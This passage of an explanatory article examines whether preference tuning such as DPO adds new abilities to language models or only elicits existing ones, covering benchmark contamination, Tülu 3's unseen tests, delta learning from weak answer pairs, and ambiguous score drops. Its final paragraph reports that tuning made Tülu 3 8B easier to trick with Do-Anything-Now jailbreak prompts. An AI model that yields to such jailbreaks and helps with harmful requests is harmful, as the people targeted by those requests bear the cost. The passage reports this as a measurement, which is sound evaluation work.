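| Retention: the model kept an ability | No meaningful loss, but no gain either | The same test before tuning, with the largest acceptable loss fixed in advance |
| Elicitation: the model shows an ability it already had | The starting model also succeeds with better instructions or more attempts | A well-prompted starting model; many samples per question |
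| Similar tasks in the training data | The gain is largest on tasks that resemble the pairs | Retraining without the similar pairs; SFT on the chosen answers alone |
| Leaked test questions | The gain disappears on new questions of the same kind | Freshly written questions; retraining without the leaked ones |
| Transfer of a new ability | The gain survives all these controls | All of the above |

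A better prompt closed about half of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT on the Bradley–Terry scale. Adding examples to GPT-3's prompt cut InstructGPT's win rate against it from 85% to 71%.

Sampling many answers tests for elicitation more thoroughly. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

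A starting model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If tuning raises its success rate to 60%, the one-attempt score rises sharply, even though the model could already solve the problem. Problems that the tuned model solves regularly and the starting model never solves in hundreds of attempts would be better evidence of a new ability. The answers must be hard to guess, since 100 random guesses at a four-option question would almost certainly include the right one.

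Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen answers alone shows whether the comparison with rejected answers contributed to the benchmark gain. If SFT gives the same gain as preference tuning, the model may have just picked up facts, methods or a layout from the chosen answers.

### TruthfulQA questions in UltraFeedback

TruthfulQA is the best-documented case of leaked questions in preference tuning. In *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, natolambert warned that the UltraFeedback data set contained the benchmark's prompts and had probably inflated the scores of models such as Zephyr-7b-beta. The data set's description, *UltraFeedback*, lists TruthfulQA among the sources of its roughly 64,000 prompts. Saeidi and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, so their truthfulness results are convincing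 only if their version of the data excluded the leaked questions.

Later work left out the TruthfulQA prompts. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of open models built on Llama 3.1, whose preference data included UltraFeedback without those prompts. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) started from the same 8-billion-parameter SFT model and used only UltraFeedback prompts that also appear in the Tülu 3 version. It repeated the experiment with Open Assistant 2, a set of conversations written by volunteers.

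| Training after SFT | TruthfulQA score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.8 |
| DPO on Tülu 3's full preference data | 56.1 |
| DPO on cleaned UltraFeedback, best answer over worst | 62.2 |
| SFT on the best answers to the same UltraFeedback prompts | 57.1 |
| DPO on Open Assistant 2, best answer over worst | 48.4 |
| SFT on the best Open Assistant 2 answers | 46.9 |

Leaked prompts can't explain most of the gain, since a large gain remains without them. How much they added to earlier scores is still unknown. Measuring that would take two otherwise identical runs, one with the leaked prompts and one without.

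The gain may still come from training on similar tasks. Cleaned UltraFeedback keeps prompts from FalseQA, a set of questions with false premises, and training a model to reject false premises could easily help it answer questions about popular misconceptions. Cleaned UltraFeedback also has about nine times as many prompts as Pan and colleagues' Open Assistant set, so comparing the two doesn't show what caused the gain. Imitating the best UltraFeedback answers gave two thirds of DPO's gain, which suggests that much of the gain came from the content of good answers.

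The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA also had a flaw that could have inflated scores. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* introduces a corrected version and reports that models scored about the same on both, so the flaw probably had little effect on past results.

### Tülu 3's development and unseen tests

Developers can overfit to a benchmark without training on it, by trying many data mixtures and keeping the one that scores best. Lambert and colleagues guarded against this by splitting their tests into a development suite, which they used to guide their choices, and an unseen suite, whose scores they didn't look at until the models were finished.

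The table shows how scores changed during the preference stage, which used a length-normalised form of DPO. Each row pairs a development test with an unseen test of a similar skill.

| Development test → unseen test | 8B, development | 8B, unseen | 70B, development | 70B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU → GPQA | 65.9 → 68.7 | 31.9 → 31.2 | 78.9 → 83.3 | 43.3 → 48.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard → AGIEval | 67.9 → 65.8 | 56.2 → 61.8 | 82.7 → 81.8 | 73.2 → 75.0 |
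| MATH → DeepMind Mathematics | 31.5 → 42.0 | 32.3 → 33.0 | 53.7 → 62.3 | 49.7 → 49.4 |
| HumanEval → BigCodeBench | 86.2 → 83.9 | 11.5 → 9.5 | 92.9 → 92.4 | 12.2 → 23.0 |
| IFEval → IFEval-OOD | 72.8 → 81.1 | 17.6 → 23.9 | 82.1 → 82.6 | 26.8 → 26.4 |
| Average | 64.9 → 68.3 | 29.9 → 31.9 | 78.1 → 80.5 | 41.0 → 44.4 |

Lambert and colleagues conclude that their recipe generalises well, and the average scores support this, but results on individual skills are much less consistent. Preference tuning raised the MATH score by about ten points in both models but barely changed the DeepMind Mathematics score. Formatting is part of the reason. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language for formulas. The tuned models also used LaTeX on DeepMind Mathematics, where it often disrupted their working and the program that extracts answers. Lambert and colleagues accept that they overfitted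 to MATH to some extent.

Tülu 3 introduces IFEval-OOD, an instruction-following test with 52 constraints that IFEval lacks, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. It is a good check on whether IFEval gains depend on similar training data, because nearly a third of the 8B model's preference pairs used constraint types from IFEval's list. The 8B model gained 8.3 points on IFEval and 6.3 on IFEval-OOD, so most of the improvement seems to have carried over to new constraints. The 70B model gained almost nothing on either test, possibly because its preference data lacked one of the 8B model's instruction-following sets.

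Lambert and colleagues also take the large gap between IFEval and IFEval-OOD scores as a sign that models in general overfit to IFEval. The gap alone is weak evidence, since the new constraints may be harder. For example, one requires each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet.

The 70B model's result on BigCodeBench is the strongest hint of a new ability. The number of tasks it solved rose from 18 to 34 out of 148 hard programming tasks, counting a task as solved if any of ten attempts passed. Greater consistency alone would raise this score less than it would raise a single-attempt score. But the SFT model might have solved the extra tasks if given several hundred attempts.

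Preference tuning evidently helped the models use what they already knew (elicitation) more than it added facts. The 8B model's MMLU score rose by 2.8 points in a version of the test that asks for written reasoning before the answer. On PopQA, which tests recall of obscure facts without written reasoning, the 8B model's score stayed at 29.3 and the 70B model's fell from 48.6 to 46.3.

Questions from an unseen suite can still appear in the training data, so Lambert and colleagues searched their training prompts for them. They counted a test question as leaked if more than half of its tokens lay in eight-token sequences that also appeared in a single training prompt. If a training set overlapped with more than 2% of any test's questions, they removed either the whole set or the matching prompts. They removed 11.3% of the prompts in NuminaMath-TIR, a set of mathematics problems, because those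 prompts matched questions in MATH.

This search can miss reworded questions, and it can't check the private data on which Meta pretrained Llama 3.1. Leaked questions in that data would affect scores both before and after preference tuning, so they could explain a gain only if tuning made the model better at retrieving memorised answers.

### Learning from pairs of weak answers

A model that improves after learning only from answers worse than its own can't simply be copying better answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that the difference in quality between two paired answers, the "delta", can be enough to improve a model even when both answers are weak.

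They first showed the effect with bold section headings, which are easy to count. Llama 3.2 3B initially wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it at 6.1. From the pairs that preferred three headings, the model had learned to write more headings and went far beyond the number in its examples, which is a kind of generalisation, though an undesirable one.

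Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to the Tülu 3 8B SFT model. One small model wrote all the chosen answers, a smaller one from the same family wrote all the rejected ones, and no judge checked which was better. The last column averages ten benchmarks and leaves out AlpacaEval 2, which they include in their average.

| Preference pairs | GSM8K score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | GSM8K score after tuning | Average of ten benchmarks |
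|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 76.0 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 66.2 | 79.8 | 63.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 75.7 | 81.5 | 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 77.7 | 83.4 | 66.1 |
| Tülu 3's own pairs | Several models | 84.2 | 66.1 |

Training on the best preference pairs from weak models worked as well as training on Tülu 3's own data, for which GPT-4o had picked the best answers from much larger models. The GSM8K result with Qwen2.5 1.5B is especially clear, because the tuned model gained almost four points by training on data from a model that scored ten points below it.

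Other gains are less surprising. Qwen2.5 3B had about the same overall average as the SFT model, but it scored twice as high on MATH (63.1 against 31.2) and ten points higher on TruthfulQA. The tuned model gained more than ten points on each of these tests, and better "chosen" answers in the preference pairs could explain that. The prompts also included mathematics problems, so the higher mathematics scores don't show transfer from ordinary chat.

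Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model, and its average score on eight tests rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Two controls support the importance of the difference in quality between the paired answers. The average fell to 63.2 when the pairs were reversed, and to 62.7 after SFT on the model's own answers. The gain is small, but the model never saw a chosen answer better than it could already write, so elicitation is the natural explanation. Such pairs can steer a model away from typical mistakes without showing it how to do anything new.

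Geng and colleagues also prove that the effect can occur in a simple classifier. Let the unit vectors θ_c and θ_r describe the models behind the chosen and rejected labels, and let θ* describe a perfect classifier. Training moves the student, on average, in the direction θ_c − θ_r, and

$$\langle\theta_c-\theta_r,\ \theta^*\rangle=\cos(\theta_c,\theta^*)-\cos(\theta_r,\theta^*)$$

The update's component towards the perfect classifier is positive whenever the chosen labels come from the more accurate model, however poor both models are. If the two models are 70% and 60% accurate, their cosines with the perfect classifier are 0.59 and 0.31, so the component is 0.28. The student still gets worse if the rest of the update reinforces its errors. That is unlikely for randomly chosen models with thousands of dimensions, and at least 90% of such pairs would improve a student that is 80% accurate.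 Real language models learn from similar text and may share errors, so the proof's assumption that their mistakes are unrelated is optimistic.

The recipe also worked on an earlier model, OLMo 2 7B. Weak pairs raised its average from 50.0 to 55.0, while the developers' own pairs raised it to 54.8. The Olmo 3 team later built a large share of its pairs in a similar way, by pairing a larger model's answers with a smaller one's. But the larger model had 32 billion parameters, far more than Olmo 3 7B, so Olmo 3 7B's scores don't show whether weak answers are enough.

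### Does the delta matter more than the chosen answer?

Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen answers matters most. Improving the chosen answers while keeping the difference in quality between chosen and rejected answers about the same raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 7 to 9 points. Widening that difference without changing the chosen answers raised it by only about 1 point.

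They also show that DPO can reduce to SFT if the rejected answers come from the model in training. With a small β, every pair has nearly the same weight in the DPO gradient, β/2. The push against rejected answers then averages out, because for any model

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=0$$

The remaining effect is mostly to push the model towards the chosen answers. In the experiments, this form of DPO and SFT on the same chosen answers scored within a point of each other on MMLU, IFEval, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO led by 0.3 points with the Open Assistant data and by 1.8 with UltraFeedback.

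The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Geng and colleagues took rejected answers from a different, weaker model, so the effects of training against them don't cancel out. They also found that the quality of the chosen answers matters until it reaches the level of the model being trained. Most of Pan and colleagues' evidence for further gains comes from AlpacaEval 2, a preference-based test. On GSM8K, their better chosen answers added only 0.7 points when the difference in quality was large and 2.8 when it was small. Even training on their pairs of low-quality and worst answers from UltraFeedback raised the GSM8K score from 76.8 to 79.3.

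A larger quality gap between the preferred and rejected answers doesn't always help. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models as sources of the answers, and found that gains levelled off once the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made the tuned model worse than it was before tuning. In those runs, both answers became less likely. Since both were much better than the tuned model's own answers, the model may have been unlearning good behaviour.

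### Which pairs improve reasoning

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, asked which differences between the chosen and rejected solutions in a preference pair help a reasoning model. They trained Nemotron-8B on mathematics pairs and tested it on mathematics, science and code. A 3-billion-parameter model wrote every rejected solution, and models with 4 to 49 billion parameters wrote the chosen ones.

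Training on pairs with stronger chosen solutions hardly improved mathematics scores but steadily improved science and code scores, even though the pairs contained only mathematics. This is closer to transfer than a gain on GSM8K after training on similar problems would be. But the model could already reason about science and code, so the training may have elicited better reasoning habits. The rejected solutions stayed the same, so stronger chosen solutions also widened the quality gap between chosen and rejected solutions. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the gap or the quality of the chosen solutions mattered.

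Lee and colleagues also varied whether the preferred and rejected solutions in a pair reached the right final answer. Nemotron-8B scored about 71.1% on mathematics before tuning and between 71.9% and 73.0% after training on each of the four combinations. Even training on pairs with a wrong solution labelled as better than a right one brought a small gain. The researchers conclude that most of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning, not the final answer. But any brief training on such solutions might help a little, for example by making the model's output tidier. Training on the same pairs with randomly assigned labels would distinguish between the two explanations.

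An LLM judge rated the reasoning in each solution on five features, including factual accuracy and whether each step follows from the last. Selecting the pairs whose solutions differed most in the coherence of their steps worked best overall. With about 5,000 selected pairs, the model did roughly as well as with all 16,500.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar tests

Research on image recognition offers a more formal way to judge generalisation. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted many models' accuracy on familiar images against accuracy on images from a different source. With both axes rescaled, the points often fell close to a straight line, but the relationship was much weaker for some kinds of difference between the two sets of images.

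With such a trend, we can ask whether a method improves unfamiliar accuracy by more than its effect on familiar accuracy would predict. If f is the fitted trend, a model's advantage beyond it is

$$E=A_{\text{unfamiliar}}-f\big(A_{\text{familiar}}\big)$$

Suppose that models that score 80% on a familiar test usually score 60% on an unfamiliar one, and models that score 85% usually score 66%. If tuning moves a model from 80% and 60% to 85% and 66%, it has improved on both tests but stayed on the trend. If tuning moves it to 85% and 70% instead, it is four points above the trend, which suggests that the method helps especially with unfamiliar material.

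Tülu 3's mathematics scores show how the comparison could work for language models. The 8B model beat Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on MATH (43.7 against 42.5) but trailed it on DeepMind Mathematics (35.4 against 39.3). The 70B model also beat its Llama counterpart on MATH (63.0 against 56.4) but was well behind on DeepMind Mathematics (49.8 against 62.4). Tülu 3 would therefore fall below a trend drawn through the Llama models. However, establishing a trend would require many more models, and Llama's developers may have used DeepMind Mathematics during development.

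The method doesn't carry over directly to a plot of win rates against benchmark scores. In the image experiments, both tests score whether the label is correct, and only the images change. AlpacaEval and MMLU also differ in what counts as a good answer. If tuning made a model's answers longer and more appealing to the judge, its win rate would rise and its MMLU score might stay level. The model would then fall below the trend even if it had learned exactly which kinds of answers the judge rates highly and gave them to every new chat prompt. We can interpret distance from a trend as generalisation only when both axes use the same criterion, as with IFEval and IFEval-OOD or one judge's verdicts on two subjects.

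### When a benchmark score falls

A falling score is just as ambiguous, because the model may have lost an ability or the test may no longer match how people use it. Many older benchmarks show a model several worked examples and test whether it can continue the pattern. This format suits a base model, but people usually give a chatbot a question and some instructions.

Lambert and colleagues tested models on DeepMind Mathematics with two styles of prompt, plain instructions and worked examples adapted from base-model tests. Gemma 2 9B's chat version scored 45.9% with plain instructions and 18.0% with worked examples, and Qwen2.5 7B's scored 54.7% and 21.2%. The style of prompt can also reverse the apparent effect of preference tuning. For a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on the older Tülu 2 data, the version with DPO scored lower than the one without it when given worked examples (18.6% against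 21.7%), but slightly higher when given plain instructions (14.5% against 13.6%).

Testing both checkpoints with both styles, and with many attempts per question, can help separate the two readings. If the tuned model's score recovers under a suitable prompt, the model still has the ability. If it does worse under every reasonable prompt and rarely succeeds in many attempts, it is more likely to have lost the ability. Researchers have to choose the prompts before seeing the results, because trying formats until a score recovers is another form of overfitting. Lambert and colleagues reduced this risk by designing their unseen tests with older models.

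Some losses are hard to explain by a mismatched prompt. During preference tuning, the 8B Tülu 3 model's score on Do-Anything-Now, a set of 300 prompts that try to trick a model into helping with harmful requests, fell from 88.3% to 69.7%. The test uses ordinary chat prompts and a separate classifier to detect refusals, so the model had almost certainly become easier to trick, even though its average benchmark score rose.
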